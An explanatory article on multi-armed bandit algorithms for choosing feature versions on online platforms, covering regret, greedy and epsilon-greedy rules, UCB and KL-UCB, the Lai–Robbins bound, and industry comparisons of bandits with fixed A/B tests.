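# Multi-armed bandits for tuning platform features: choosing versions by user behaviour and what the learning costs

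## Choosing between versions of a feature while people are using it

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly picks one of several options, sees only the result of the option picked, and tries to get the highest total result. Online platforms face this problem when they have several versions of a button, message, page layout or ranking rule and do not know which works best on their users. "Bandit" also refers to the algorithms used for the problem, which keep adjusting the share of users who see each version as responses come in. The problem goes back to a 1933 paper on medical treatments, and websites took it up around 2010.

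Suppose a platform has two designs for its sign-up button. Visitors sign up 5% of the time when they see button A and 6% of the time when they see button B, but the platform doesn't know these rates. It expects 20,000 visitors, and it can show each one a single button and record whether that visitor signs up.

Each button is an arm, one of the versions that the algorithm can show. The reward is the user outcome that the algorithm is designed to maximise, here 1 for a sign-up and 0 otherwise. The platform never learns whether a visitor who ignored A would have responded to B. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) calls this limitation bandit feedback. The platform therefore has to use some visits for exploration, which means showing a button that currently looks worse in order to learn about it. Exploitation means showing the button that looks best so far.

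The familiar way to choose between versions of a feature is a fixed test, or A/B test, which splits users between them in proportions set in advance, typically half and half. When the test ends, the platform gives everyone the winning version.

### Regret: what learning costs

Regret is the expected reward lost by not having shown the best arm to everyone from the start. To compute it, take each arm's gap, the difference between its true rate and the best arm's true rate. Every showing of an arm loses, on average, exactly that arm's gap. Adding up the losses arm by arm gives the formula in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) and most other treatments:

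regret = sum over all arms of (gap of the arm) × (expected number of showings of the arm)

Button B has a gap of zero, so showing it adds no regret. Button A has a gap of 0.01, so a fixed test that splits 20,000 visitors equally has a regret of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 sign-ups. The test yields about 500 sign-ups from A and 600 from B, which is 100 fewer than the 1,200 expected from showing B to everyone. A platform cannot calculate this regret exactly from its logs, because the formula needs the true sign-up rates, and chance alone moves the total number of sign-ups by about 30 in either direction.

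The 100 sign-ups buy near-certainty. With 10,000 visitors per button, A finishes ahead only about once in a thousand tests. A shorter test costs less and errs more often, and an error costs something too, because the remaining visitors then all get the worse button. Slivkins calls the general scheme explore-first: show each arm a set number of times, then commit to the one with the higher average. For the two buttons and 20,000 visitors, the normal approximation gives these figures:

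| Showings of each button in the test | Sign-ups lost during the test | Chance that A wins | Expected loss afterwards | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 38% | 75 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16% | 29 | 39 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 8% | 13 | 33 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1.4% | 1 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0 | 100 |

A test of about 2,000 showings per button loses the fewest sign-ups, but only someone who already knew the gap between the two rates could have picked that length. If the rates had been 5% and 10%, the same test would have lost 100 sign-ups, when a few hundred showings of each button would have been enough to identify the better one.

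### Why always showing the leader fails

One option is to drop the test and show every visitor whichever button has the higher average so far. Computer scientists call this the greedy rule, and it only exploits.

Both averages start at zero, and a coin toss settles each tie. Most visitors do not sign up, so the tie lasts for about 18 visitors on average, until somebody does. If that visitor saw A, then A's average rises above zero and stays there, because later failures can lower it but never bring it back to zero. B's average stays at zero because the rule no longer shows B to anyone. The first sign-up comes from A with probability 5/(5 + 6), so in five cases out of eleven the worse button keeps all the traffic and the site loses about 200 sign-ups in 20,000 visitors.

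Averaged over lucky and unlucky runs, the greedy rule loses about 91 sign-ups, hardly better than the equal split, and it keeps losing them at the same rate for as long as it runs. After 200,000 visitors it has lost about 910, while a platform that tested on the first 20,000 and then switched to the winner has lost little more than 100.

A longer warm-up makes the trap rarer but doesn't remove it. If the platform first shows each button to 100 visitors, B gets three sign-ups or fewer about one time in seven, an average of at most 3%. If A's average then settles near its true 5%, the platform never shows B again, so B's low average is never corrected. The trap can also occur when rewards are common. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example in which one option always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 1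 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. After one try of each, the better option has given nothing one time in four, and the greedy rule never tries it again. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to missing feedback. If the platform could see how each visitor would have responded to both buttons, it would keep updating B's average whichever button it showed, and the greedy rule would work.

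The textbook case against the greedy rule rests on small examples like these. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), which studies people who choose one after another using earlier people's results, proved lower bounds on the chance of getting stuck. Its authors knew of no earlier general result of this kind. A sequel, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), concludes that a positive chance of such a failure is typical when the number of arms is finite. Most of the notable results in the greedy rule's favour concern contextual bandits, where the algorithm picks an arm for each user using information about that user.

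### Epsilon-greedy: a repair with a running cost

The simplest fix is to force a little exploration. Epsilon-greedy shows a randomly picked button to a small fixed share of visitors, ε, and the current leader to everyone else. With ε at 10%, even the trailing button reaches 5% of visitors, or 1,000 in every 20,000, so its average keeps updating and can't stay stuck at an unlucky value.

Recovery can still be slow. After 1,000 showings, B's average is typically off by about 0.75 percentage points, which is most of the one-point gap the platform is trying to detect. After 10,000 showings, which take 200,000 visitors if B is trailing, the error falls to about 0.24 points, and B has very probably taken the lead.

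The platform keeps losing sign-ups after B takes the lead, because one visitor in ten still gets a random button, and half of those visitors get A. For as long as the rule runs, 50,000 of every million visitors see A, which means 500 lost sign-ups.

A smaller ε reduces this permanent loss but slows the learning. A rough version of Foster and Rakhlin's proof shows the tradeoff. With K arms, each arm has had at least about εt/K random showings by the time visitor t arrives. The error in an arm's average shrinks with the square root of the number of showings, so it is about √(K/(εt)), and this limits how much the platform can lose by showing that visitor the leader. Summed over T visitors, the loss from trusting a wrong leader is of the order √(KT/ε). The random showings lose at most εT in total. The two terms balance when ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), and total regret then grows in proportion to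 T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. A platform that expects a thousand times as many visitors should therefore use an ε one tenth as large.

Slivkins reaches the same growth rate without fixing the number of visitors in advance, by letting ε shrink as they arrive. In the simplest form, visitor t gets a random button with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at the thousandth visitor and 1% at the millionth. About 15,000 of the first million visitors get a random button, and showing A at random loses about 75 sign-ups instead of 500. The average loss per visitor falls towards zero, which does not happen with a constant ε.

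Even the shrinking schedule does not depend on the results. Suppose there is a third button, C, that only 1% of visitors use. With ε at 10%, each button gets a third of the random showings. Those showings lose about 1,670 sign-ups per million visitors for C and about 330 for A, although a few hundred showings would have been enough to rule C out. Upper-confidence-bound rules and Thompson sampling reduce this waste by using each arm's results so far to decide how much more to explore it.

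### From medical trials to websites

In his 1933 paper in the statistics journal *Biometrika*, William R. Thompson considered how to choose between two treatments while patients are still arriving. In a standard trial, patients go on receiving a treatment even after early data show it to be clearly inferior (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026, *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*). Thompson proposed giving more patients the treatment that looked more promising, in line with the probability that it was the better one given the data so far. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), this seems to have been the first adaptive trial design proposed.

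The statistician Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern form in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). He imagined two coins of unknown bias and a player who earns a dollar for every head and wants to earn as much as possible over n tosses. Robbins stressed that there is "no terminal decision to make." Nobody has to declare at the end which coin is better, whereas a fixed test exists to produce that declaration.

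Robbins first examined a rule that stays with a coin after a head and switches after a tail. In the worst case, this rule loses 17.2 cents per toss in the long run, compared with 50 cents for picking a coin at random and sticking to it. The rule is almost useless for sign-up buttons because nearly every showing ends without a sign-up, so it switches nearly every time. By Robbins's formula, it loses 99.5 sign-ups per 20,000 visitors, compared with 100 for the equal split.

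Robbins's other rule, which has lasted better, is to toss the coin with the higher average so far, except on certain tosses, fixed in advance, when the player must use a specified coin. These forced tosses never stop but become rarer. For example, a platform could force button A on visitors 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and button B on the visitor after each of those, so about 2,000 of the first million visitors would get a forced button. Robbins showed that under any such schedule the average loss per toss tends to zero, whatever the two coins are. Epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε is similar but picks the forced tosses at random.

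The name also dates from the 1950s. Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how animals and people learn, had a machine built with two levers that paid out at different unknown rates. They called it a two-armed bandit, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) objects to the term in *Don’t call it a bandit* because every slot machine loses the player money on average, so the best strategy in a casino is not to play. A platform doesn't have that option because it must show its visitors some button.

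Slivkins dates the first use of bandits on the web to 2007, for placing advertisements, followed by web search in 2008 and the choice of news stories in 2010. By January 2013, Google (2013) was describing a bandit as the engine of the website experiments in its Analytics product. The economics of websites help explain the appeal of bandits. Scott (2014) argued in *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy* that the main cost of an online experiment is opportunity cost. The visitors arrive anyway, but the platform loses the sign-ups that a better version would have won from them, and regret measures this loss.

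### What the standard model takes for granted

The calculations for the two buttons assume a stochastic bandit. As Slivkins defines it, the algorithm observes the reward from each arm it shows before choosing the next, and each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Live platforms often violate these conditions.

Rewards may come late. A click arrives within seconds, but a platform that counts only confirmed accounts may wait a day, and one that measures whether new users are still active after a month must wait that long. Thousands of other visitors will have seen a button in the meantime. Busy sites also tend to update their algorithms in batches, often once a day, so the algorithm splits each day's visitors between versions using the previous day's data.

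An arm's average reward may also change over time. Weekend visitors can differ from weekday visitors, an advertising campaign can bring in a new crowd, and a design can draw clicks merely because it is new. Such changes can bias a bandit's comparison between versions in a way that an equal split avoids, because a bandit changes the share of visitors who see each version over time. A button shown mostly on a good Saturday will look better than it is. Foster and Rakhlin acknowledge that changing environments matter in deployment but leave them out of their monograph. Slivkins describes variants of the problem that relax the assumption of stable rewards, from rewards that may shift only a little between rounds to rewards that an adversary picks to defeat the algorithm.

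The model also treats each visitor as a new draw, unaffected by anything the platform has shown before. That is plausible for a sign-up button, which most people see once or twice, but much less so for a notification or a ranked feed. The same person returns to those every day, and what the platform shows on Monday can change how they respond on Friday.

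## When to use a bandit and when a fixed test

When a platform compares versions of a feature, a fixed test usually loses more sign-ups than a bandit while it runs, but it gives a better estimate of how much the versions differ. The choice between them depends mainly on the number of versions, how soon users respond, how long the winner will stay in use, and whether anyone needs to know the size of the difference.

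### What a fixed test costs

Before a fixed test starts, the platform chooses how many users to include, and the usual method limits two kinds of error. The significance level, typically 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference between versions that are really identical. Power, typically 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, give the standard formula for the number of users who must see each version. At those two settings it is:

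n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of a single user's response. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% level and 80% power. For a yes-or-no outcome, s² is the rate times one minus the rate, which averages about 0.052 for sign-up rates of 5% and 6%. With d at 0.01, each button needs about 8,150 visitors, and showing button A to that many people loses about 82 sign-ups.

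Small differences take many more visitors to detect because the formula divides by d squared. If B's true rate were 5.5%, each button would need about 31,200 visitors. Each showing of A would lose half as many sign-ups on average as before, but the whole test would lose about 156.

Extra versions add groups to the test, and they also give luck more chances to produce a false winner. If a platform compares 49 new buttons with its existing one at the 5% level, two or three will seem different even when all fifty are identical. The Bonferroni correction, which Google uses in its own example, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each group has to be larger. The following figures assume that one button has a 6% sign-up rate and all the others 5%:

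| Buttons | Visitors per button | Visitors in total | Sign-ups lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,150 | 16,300 | 82 |
| 10 | 13,600 | 136,000 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 17,700 | 885,000 | 8,670 |

A site with 1,000 visitors a day could compare two buttons in just over two weeks, but would need almost two and a half years to compare fifty.

The longer the winner stays in use, the less the 82 sign-ups lost in the test matter. Over two million visitors, replacing A with B gains 20,000 sign-ups, and the loss is 0.4% of that gain. Over 20,000 visitors, B gains only 200 sign-ups, and the loss is 41% of the gain.

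### How much a bandit can save

Part of this cost comes from the standard formula rather than from the fixed split. Feit and Berman argue that a company trying to maximise profit has little reason to guard so strictly against false alarms, because choosing between two identical versions by mistake costs nothing. They pick the test size that gives the highest expected total over the test and the rollout together. If N users will see the feature in all, and σ is the typical spread of true rates between versions, the best number per version is:

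n = √( (N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)² ) − ¾(s/σ)²

A company can estimate σ from its past tests. If its buttons typically differ by one percentage point and it expects 20,000 visitors, the formula gives a test size of about 1,400 visitors per button. With true rates of 5% and 6%, the expected total loss is then about 35 sign-ups, compared with 82 for the standard test. The test size grows with the square root of N. For two million visitors, it is about 17,700 per button, more than in the standard test, because a wrong choice would affect more people.

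Feit and Berman compared this smaller test with Thompson sampling, the rule from Thompson's 1933 paper on medical treatments. Their example, based on 2,101 past website tests, had 100,000 visitors and click rates of around 68%. Compared with always showing the better page, the standard test lost 633 clicks, the smaller test lost 157 and Thompson sampling lost 21. Shrinking the fixed test avoided most of the loss without a new system. The smaller test picked the worse page one time in ten, usually when the two pages were nearly equal. Thompson sampling's advantage grew with the number of versions, although the simulation favoured it by updating it after every visitor.

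Google's simulations for its Analytics product show much larger savings, but most of them come from stopping early. Google assumed 100 visits a day and two versions that convert 4% and 5% of visitors. A fixed test with 95% power takes 223 days and loses about 112 conversions by showing half the visitors the worse version. Over 500 simulated runs, the bandit finished 175 days sooner on average, saved 97.5 conversions and chose the right version 482 times. An equal split stopped on the same days would have saved about 88 conversions, so moving traffic towards the leader saved only about 10 more. With six versions, the fixed test takes 919 days and the bandit 88. An equal split lasting 88 days would lose about 117 conversions and the bandit lost about 52, so moving traffic saved about 65.

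### DoorDash's bandit platform

*Accelerating experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform* (Huang and Weinstein, 2025) explains why DoorDash, a food-delivery company, found fixed tests too wasteful. Its experimenters had to keep sending users to losing versions until the planned end date. Teams with many ideas to test, such as those tuning the settings of a machine-learning model, also found it tedious to wait for one fixed test after another. A bandit would let them discard weak ideas early and concentrate on a short list.

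A DoorDash team first enters its versions and defines the reward. If the team cares about several metrics, the platform combines them into one number. A program collects new results, typically once a day, and updates each version's posterior, a probability distribution over how good that version may be. It draws values from these distributions many times and counts how often each version comes out best. A version that comes out best in 70% of the draws gets 70% of the traffic until the next update. The posteriors describe each version's advantage over a control group. DoorDash adopted this comparison after shifting conditions skewed the results of an early design.

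The opportunity-cost argument depends on results arriving quickly compared with the length of the trial. With daily updates, the split can change only once in a two-day trial. The argument for screening depends on having many versions, some of them clearly bad. Huang and Weinstein explain why DoorDash built the platform but give no figures for the time or revenue it saved.

DoorDash reports several problems with its bandit platform. Analysts find it hard to draw conclusions about any metric outside the reward, and a returning user may see a different version from last time. Thompson sampling also needs a short list of separate options, which makes it awkward for tuning continuous settings, even though tuning was one of the uses for which fixed tests had seemed too slow. Teams had to guess a few values to try, and the platform could not use results from one value to estimate how nearby values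 would perform. DoorDash plans to add methods designed for continuous settings.

### Spotify's case for fixed tests

Spotify made the opposite choice. Its *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* (January 2026) explains that the company does not run experiments with non-contextual bandits, which look for one best version for everybody. It does use contextual bandits to personalise its product, then runs fixed tests to see whether the personalised system beats the old one.

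Spotify's main objection is that most bandits maximise a single metric. A recommendation rule that plays only songs users already love might raise listening time today but lead users to discover less new music and grow less satisfied over the following months. A bandit rewarded for listening time would send more and more people to that rule. In a fixed test, Spotify's teams also monitor guardrail metrics to catch harm that a gain in the main metric might hide.

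This objection is strong whenever a version could affect something outside the reward. A combined reward like DoorDash's helps only if the team can decide in advance how much lost discovery to accept for an extra minute of listening. After a fixed test, the team can weigh the changes that occurred. A team could also monitor guardrail metrics while a bandit runs and stop it by hand, but the comparison becomes less reliable as the bandit moves users out of the control group.

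Spotify also argues that delayed results limit what a bandit can do. The company wants to know whether users are still active after several weeks, and a bandit cannot adjust the split until those results arrive. Suppose a platform enrols all its users within two weeks and measures each of them four weeks later. Enrolment ends before the first result arrives, so the bandit splits users equally throughout. The delay matters far less in a trial that enrols new users for a year.

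A team may also be able to use an early outcome that predicts one that takes longer to measure. In *Multi-Armed Bandits and the Stitch Fix Experimentation Platform*, Amadio describes how data scientists at Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer, use a customer's predicted lifetime value as the reward for their bandits, calculating it from early signs such as order size. Spotify researchers have tried something similar for podcasts.

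Spotify's third argument is that a simple tool every team can use is more useful to the company than an efficient one that few can. More than 300 of its teams run thousands of experiments, and in one year 58 teams ran 520 on the mobile home page alone. How much this counts against bandits depends on who does the extra work. At Stitch Fix, the website's code stays the same when a team switches to a bandit, but data scientists have to write and update a reward model for each bandit. Feit and Berman's results support Spotify's position when there are only two versions, since a well-sized fixed test already captures most of the gain.

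Spotify's *What is a Multi-Armed Bandit?* says that product teams also want to know how much better a version is. The page promotes Confidence, Spotify's commercial experimentation software, which doesn't include bandits, so the company has a commercial interest in the argument. But the conflict it describes is real, because the split that earns the most sign-ups sends nearly everyone to B and leaves almost no data about A.

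An adaptive trial can aim for precision instead of reward. In *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026) find that a method that assigns more users to the versions with more variable results can beat an equal split, even in fairly small trials. The gain depends on how much the versions differ in variability, and the sign-up buttons hardly differ. The ideal split for them would be about 48% to A and 52% to B, and an equal split comes within 0.2% of the lowest achievable squared error.

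Spotify has objections to bandits, but recommends them when there is one metric with fast feedback, the stakes for each user are low, and a precise estimate is unnecessary. It names advertisements, landing pages and headlines as typical cases.

### Meta's fifty email texts

Generative AI can produce new versions of a text at almost no cost, so platforms increasingly have more candidates than they can test. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested fifty versions of a promotional email, ten by human writers and forty refined by AI.

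To produce the AI versions, a language model wrote five variants of a human text. A predictive model trained on the advertiser's past A/B tests ranked them, and the language model used the ranking to write five more. The predictive model then ranked all ten, and the top variant went to human reviewers. Meta repeated this many times to fill the forty places. Meta sent the emails to 5.1 million people in three batches and counted an email as a success if the recipient opened it. It gave all fifty texts equal shares of the first batch and used Thompson sampling to set the shares in the other two.

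The best AI text had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human text, and AI had refined all six of the top texts. Two smaller experiments, on push notifications and another email, gave gains of 46.7% and 36.2%. Part of the advantage may come from the AI having forty chances to produce a standout, while the human writers had ten. Lee and colleagues do not report purchases or other later outcomes, so the measured gain is only in opened emails.

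The predictive model ranked individual texts poorly. The text it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, below the average human text, and it ranked the eventual winner only 19th. None of its top ten AI texts beat the best human text, but its top thirty included five of the six that did. Meta therefore needed to test many texts on real recipients, which seems to favour a bandit.

Lee and colleagues checked what the bandit contributed by simulating the experiment, using each text's observed open rate as its true rate. They compared Thompson sampling with an equal split, first on the ten human texts and the model's top thirty AI texts. By about 10,000 emails, both methods almost always chose a text that beat the best human one. With only the top ten AI texts, neither method ever did, because none of those ten was better than the best human text. The quality of the winner depended on which texts were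 included and hardly at all on the allocation rule.

The allocation rule did change how many opens were lost in finding that winner. The paper reports a 66% cut in regret over 100,000 emails, but its baseline is a company that sends everyone the best human text, which no company could do without first finding out which text that was. Compared with an equal split, the natural alternative, Thompson sampling cut regret per email from 0.442 to 0.156 of an average human text's open rate, or by about 65%. The two percentages are close only because the texts in the simulation did about as well on average as the best human one. If 20% of recipients open an average human text, the equal split loses about 8,800 opens over 100,000 emails and Thompson sampling about 3,100.

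### Headlines and other short-lived content

Many of a news headline's readers may be gone by the time a fixed test ends. Yahoo used to split its front-page traffic equally between an article's headlines for an hour, then show everyone the winner. According to *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019), 95% of articles were active for less than 48 hours, and that first hour accounted for 24.36% of all impressions. In simulations, Thompson sampling with batched updates produced 13.54% more clicks than the equal split in the first hour and 3.69% more overall. The first-hour gain, on about a quarter of the traffic, adds 3.3% to the total, so nearly all of the benefit came from not splitting that hour's traffic equally.

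Headline tests are often too small to show reliably which version is better. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) studied tests that the publisher Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. A typical version got about 3,100 impressions and had a click rate of about 1.5%. By the standard formula, detecting a 20% relative improvement on that rate with 80% power takes about 28,000 impressions per version. With 3,100, a test has the same power only if the better version raises the click rate to about 2.5%.

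A plain bandit also has trouble with so little traffic, because it starts out treating all headlines as equally promising and can settle on a poor one by chance. Ye and colleagues instead started the bandit with predictions from a language model, counting each prediction as a certain number of past impressions. An upper-confidence-bound rule then showed the headline with the highest plausible reward. In simulations on the Upworthy data with short time horizons, this combination got 8–9% more clicks than running a fixed test and then committing to the winner, and 6–7% more than the same kind of bandit without predictions. The plain bandit was therefore only about 2% ahead of the fixed test.

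The language model, a small one from 2024, picked the best headline in only 47% of tests. As at Meta, its predictions were more useful for guiding a trial than for replacing one.

Software for publishers now largely uses bandits. Parse.ly's *How Headline Testing works* describes a tool that tests up to ten headlines with Thompson sampling. Chartbeat's *Thompson Sampling Methodology* rejects the plain fixed test because a publisher gains nothing from it until it ends.

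### Making the choice

A platform with many versions to test may still need a careful estimate for the one it adopts. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (Zhang, Fiez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-stage trial, developed largely at Amazon. The first stage is adaptive. It drops the weakest versions after each round and looks for the one most likely to beat the current version on every metric. An ordinary A/B test then compares that version with the current one. If the version chosen from fifty buttons really is one percentage point better, the A/B test needs about 16,300 visitors, in addition to those needed for the adaptive stage. Testing all fifty at once would need 885,000. The design also meets Spotify's objection about guardrails, since staff can examine every metric before the new version reaches everyone. Zhang and colleagues support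 the design with proofs and simulations rather than a live trial.

The table below summarises the conditions, with approximate cut-offs. According to the table, a fixed test is the better choice for the two sign-up buttons if the winner will stay on the site for months, even though sign-ups arrive quickly.

| Condition | Favours a bandit | Favours a fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of arms | Ten or more, with some probably much worse than others | Two or three |
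| Speed of the outcome | Minutes or hours, allowing many updates during the trial | Weeks, or longer than it takes to enrol the users |
| Lifetime of the choice | Hours or days, so a test would use up much of the audience | Months or years, so a test reaches only a small share of users |
| Need for an effect estimate | The platform only has to pick a good version | Someone needs the size of the difference, or its effect on several metrics; with many arms, screen first and then test the winner |

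## Upper-confidence-bound rules and the least that learning can cost

Epsilon-greedy explores at random, even when the results are clear. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule explores only the arms that could still be the best. For each arm it calculates an index, the highest reward rate still plausible given the data, and it shows the next visitor the arm with the highest index. Researchers call this optimism under uncertainty because the rule treats each arm's index as if it were the arm's true reward rate.

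An arm can have the highest index because it has done well or because the platform has rarely shown it. In the first case, showing it again earns sign-ups. In the second, each new result narrows the range of plausible sign-up rates, and a bad arm's index soon falls below the others.

### The UCB1 index

The standard example is UCB1, from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002). It shows every arm once and from then on uses this index:

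index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of visitors so far, n is the number of times the platform has shown that arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the platform shows the arm more often and grows slowly with total traffic, so the platform eventually shows a neglected arm again.

Suppose that after the first 1,000 visitors, the worse button looks better by chance. Button A, with a true rate of 5%, has 54 sign-ups from 900 showings, or 6%. Button B, with a true rate of 6%, has four from 100, or 4%. The greedy rule would show A next. UCB1 gives A an index of 0.06 + √(13.8/900), about 0.18, and B an index of 0.04 + √(13.8/100), about 0.41, so the next visitor sees B. Even if B's average stayed at 4%, UCB1 would show it to about 570 visitors in a row before returning to A.

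The bonus comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls below the true rate by a or more is at most e^(−2na²), and the same limit applies to the chance that it exceeds the true rate by a or more. If a equals UCB1's bonus after t visitors, the limit is t^(−4), or one in a trillion after 1,000 visitors. The limit has to be this small because the proof of UCB1's guarantee adds up the chances of error over every number of times each arm might have been shown.

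### Why regret grows with the logarithm of traffic

To bound the regret, Auer and colleagues considered what has to happen for UCB1 to show the worse button. A's index must be at least as high as B's, which requires at least one of the following:

- B's average is below its true rate by B's whole bonus or more.
- A's average is above its true rate by A's whole bonus or more.
- A's bonus is more than half the gap between the two true rates.

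If neither average is off by more than its bonus, B's index is above 6% and A's index is below 5% plus twice A's bonus. The rule can then choose A only if twice A's bonus exceeds the one-percentage-point gap.

The first two events are the rare errors that the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality limits. Together they account for fewer than four showings of A on average, however long the rule runs. The third becomes impossible once A has had 8 ln t / gap² showings. After T visitors, therefore:

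expected showings of A ≤ 8 ln T / gap² + a small constant

Each showing of the worse button loses the gap on average, so regret is at most about 8 ln T / gap. For a given pair of buttons, this limit rises by only a third when traffic grows from one million visitors to a hundred million, because ln T rises from 13.8 to 18.4.

The formula's growth rate is informative, but the number it gives can be useless. For the two buttons and a million visitors, it allows 1.1 million showings of A, which is more than the number of visitors. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, calculated how often this kind of rule actually shows each arm when rewards are normally distributed. The counts settle near the values that make all the indices equal. In their simulations with two arms and 3,000 rounds, this calculation closely matched the average regret.

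For the two buttons and a million visitors, the indices meet at about 6.6%, when UCB1 has shown A 114,000 times, so it loses about 1,140 sign-ups. Over 20,000 visitors, it shows A about 7,800 times and loses 78 sign-ups, which is not much better than the 100 lost by an equal split.

### KL-UCB: a bonus for yes-or-no outcomes

UCB1 explores too much here because its bonus has to be large enough for any reward between 0 and 1, including one that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. That reward has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for a 5% sign-up rate. After a million visitors, a button needs about 276,000 showings before its UCB1 bonus falls to one percentage point, the difference between A and B.

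Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, analysed a rule that uses the exact shape of yes-or-no data. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily results reveal that an arm's rate is p rather than q:

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

An arm's KL-UCB index is the largest q for which n × d(average, q) is at most ln t. Equivalently, it is the highest rate at which the arm's results would be at least 1/t times as likely as they are at its observed average. After 1,000 visitors, B has four sign-ups from 100 showings. That result is a thousand times less likely at a rate of 15.6% than at 4%, so B's index is 15.6%.

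Auer and colleagues had already tried a simpler repair, UCB1-Tuned, which scales the bonus to an upper estimate of each arm's variance. The three rules give these indices after the unlucky start:

| Button | Sign-ups / showings | Average | UCB1 | UCB1-Tuned | KL-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 / 900 | 6% | 18.4% | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| B | 4 / 100 | 4% | 41.2% | 17.1% | 15.6% |

All three pick B. But if B's average stayed at 4%, KL-UCB would return to A after about 230 more visitors instead of 570. The equal-index calculation, which ignores chance variation, suggests that KL-UCB loses about 118 sign-ups over a million visitors, roughly a tenth of UCB1's loss. Over 20,000 visitors it loses about 34, compared with 33 for the best fixed test for a known gap.

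Auer and colleagues found that UCB1-Tuned beat UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a limit on its regret. Garivier and Cappé later judged it "very risky" because its results varied so much between runs. They also simulated a case modelled on internet advertising, where the best of ten arms had a rate of 10% and the others had rates of 1% to 5%. KL-UCB clearly beat ordinary UCB there, even though they had given ordinary UCB a bonus only half as wide as UCB1's.

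These averages don't show that a few runs go very badly. In most runs a bandit soon ranks the arms correctly, but occasionally the best arm starts badly and the rule rarely chooses it for a long time. Garivier and Cappé used 50,000 runs because 1,000 were too few to measure the average reliably, and small simulations tended to make the riskier rules look better than they were. A team that simulates a bandit before launch can also be misled if it uses too few runs.

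Their proof for KL-UCB also uses a larger threshold, ln t + 3 ln(ln t), which is nearly twice ln t at 1,000 visitors, but they recommend plain ln t in practice.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Herbert Robbins, who had given the bandit problem its modern form in 1952, later helped to establish how much any generally reliable rule must lose in the long run. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that such a rule has to keep showing every worse arm, at a rate that depends on how hard that arm is to tell apart from the best one. In symbols:

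lim inf E[N(T)] / ln T ≥ 1 / d(μ, μ*), as T → ∞

N(T) is the number of times the rule shows a worse arm to the first T visitors, and E is the expected value. The arm's true rate is μ and the best arm's is μ*. As traffic grows without limit, the ratio on the left of the inequality cannot stay below the value on the right. The arm's share of the regret is its number of showings times its gap.

For rates of 5% and 6%, d(0.05, 0.06) is about 0.000937. With a million visitors, ln T is about 13.8, so the formula gives 13.8 / 0.000937, or roughly 14,700 showings of A. Each showing loses an average of 0.01 sign-ups, for a total of about 147.

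The argument compares two possible sites. On the first, A converts 5% of visitors and B converts 6%. On the second, A converts slightly more than 6% and B still converts 6%. Because B's conversion rate is the same on both sites, only showings of A can distinguish them. On the first site, each showing of A adds an average of about 0.00094 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of that site.

Suppose a rule stopped showing A when this evidence had reached only half of ln T. The same results would then occur on the second site with probability roughly 1/√T. Stopping A there loses sign-ups in proportion to T, so the expected loss on the second site would grow like √T. Lai and Robbins consider only rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem, so such a rule must keep showing A until the evidence reaches about ln T.

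KL-UCB stops showing A at about the same point. After many showings, B's index is close to 6%, and A's index falls to 6% when n × d(A's average, 0.06) reaches ln t. Garivier and Cappé proved that KL-UCB matches the Lai–Robbins bound for yes-or-no rewards. Lai and Robbins's own rules also reached the bound, but their indices were generally hard to compute. Lai then developed a simpler class of rules based on upper confidence bounds in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. These rules also performed well in simulations of moderate length.

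For any particular number of visitors, a rule can lose less than the lower bound. With 20,000 visitors, the formula gives 106 lost sign-ups, but an equal split loses only 100. Han and colleagues found that the formula describes their UCB rule accurately only when the gap is well above s√(K ln T / T), where s is the standard deviation of a single visitor's response and K is the number of arms. For the two buttons, this threshold is about 0.7 percentage points at 20,000 visitors and 0.12 points at a million. The actual gap of one point is only about 1.4 times the first threshold but about eight times the second.

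Even at a million visitors, a good rule can lose less than 147 sign-ups. *KL-UCB-switch* (Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues, 2018) proves for one such rule that the main term is ln T − ln(ln T) rather than ln T, which lowers the estimate to about 119 sign-ups, apart from a constant that does not grow with traffic.

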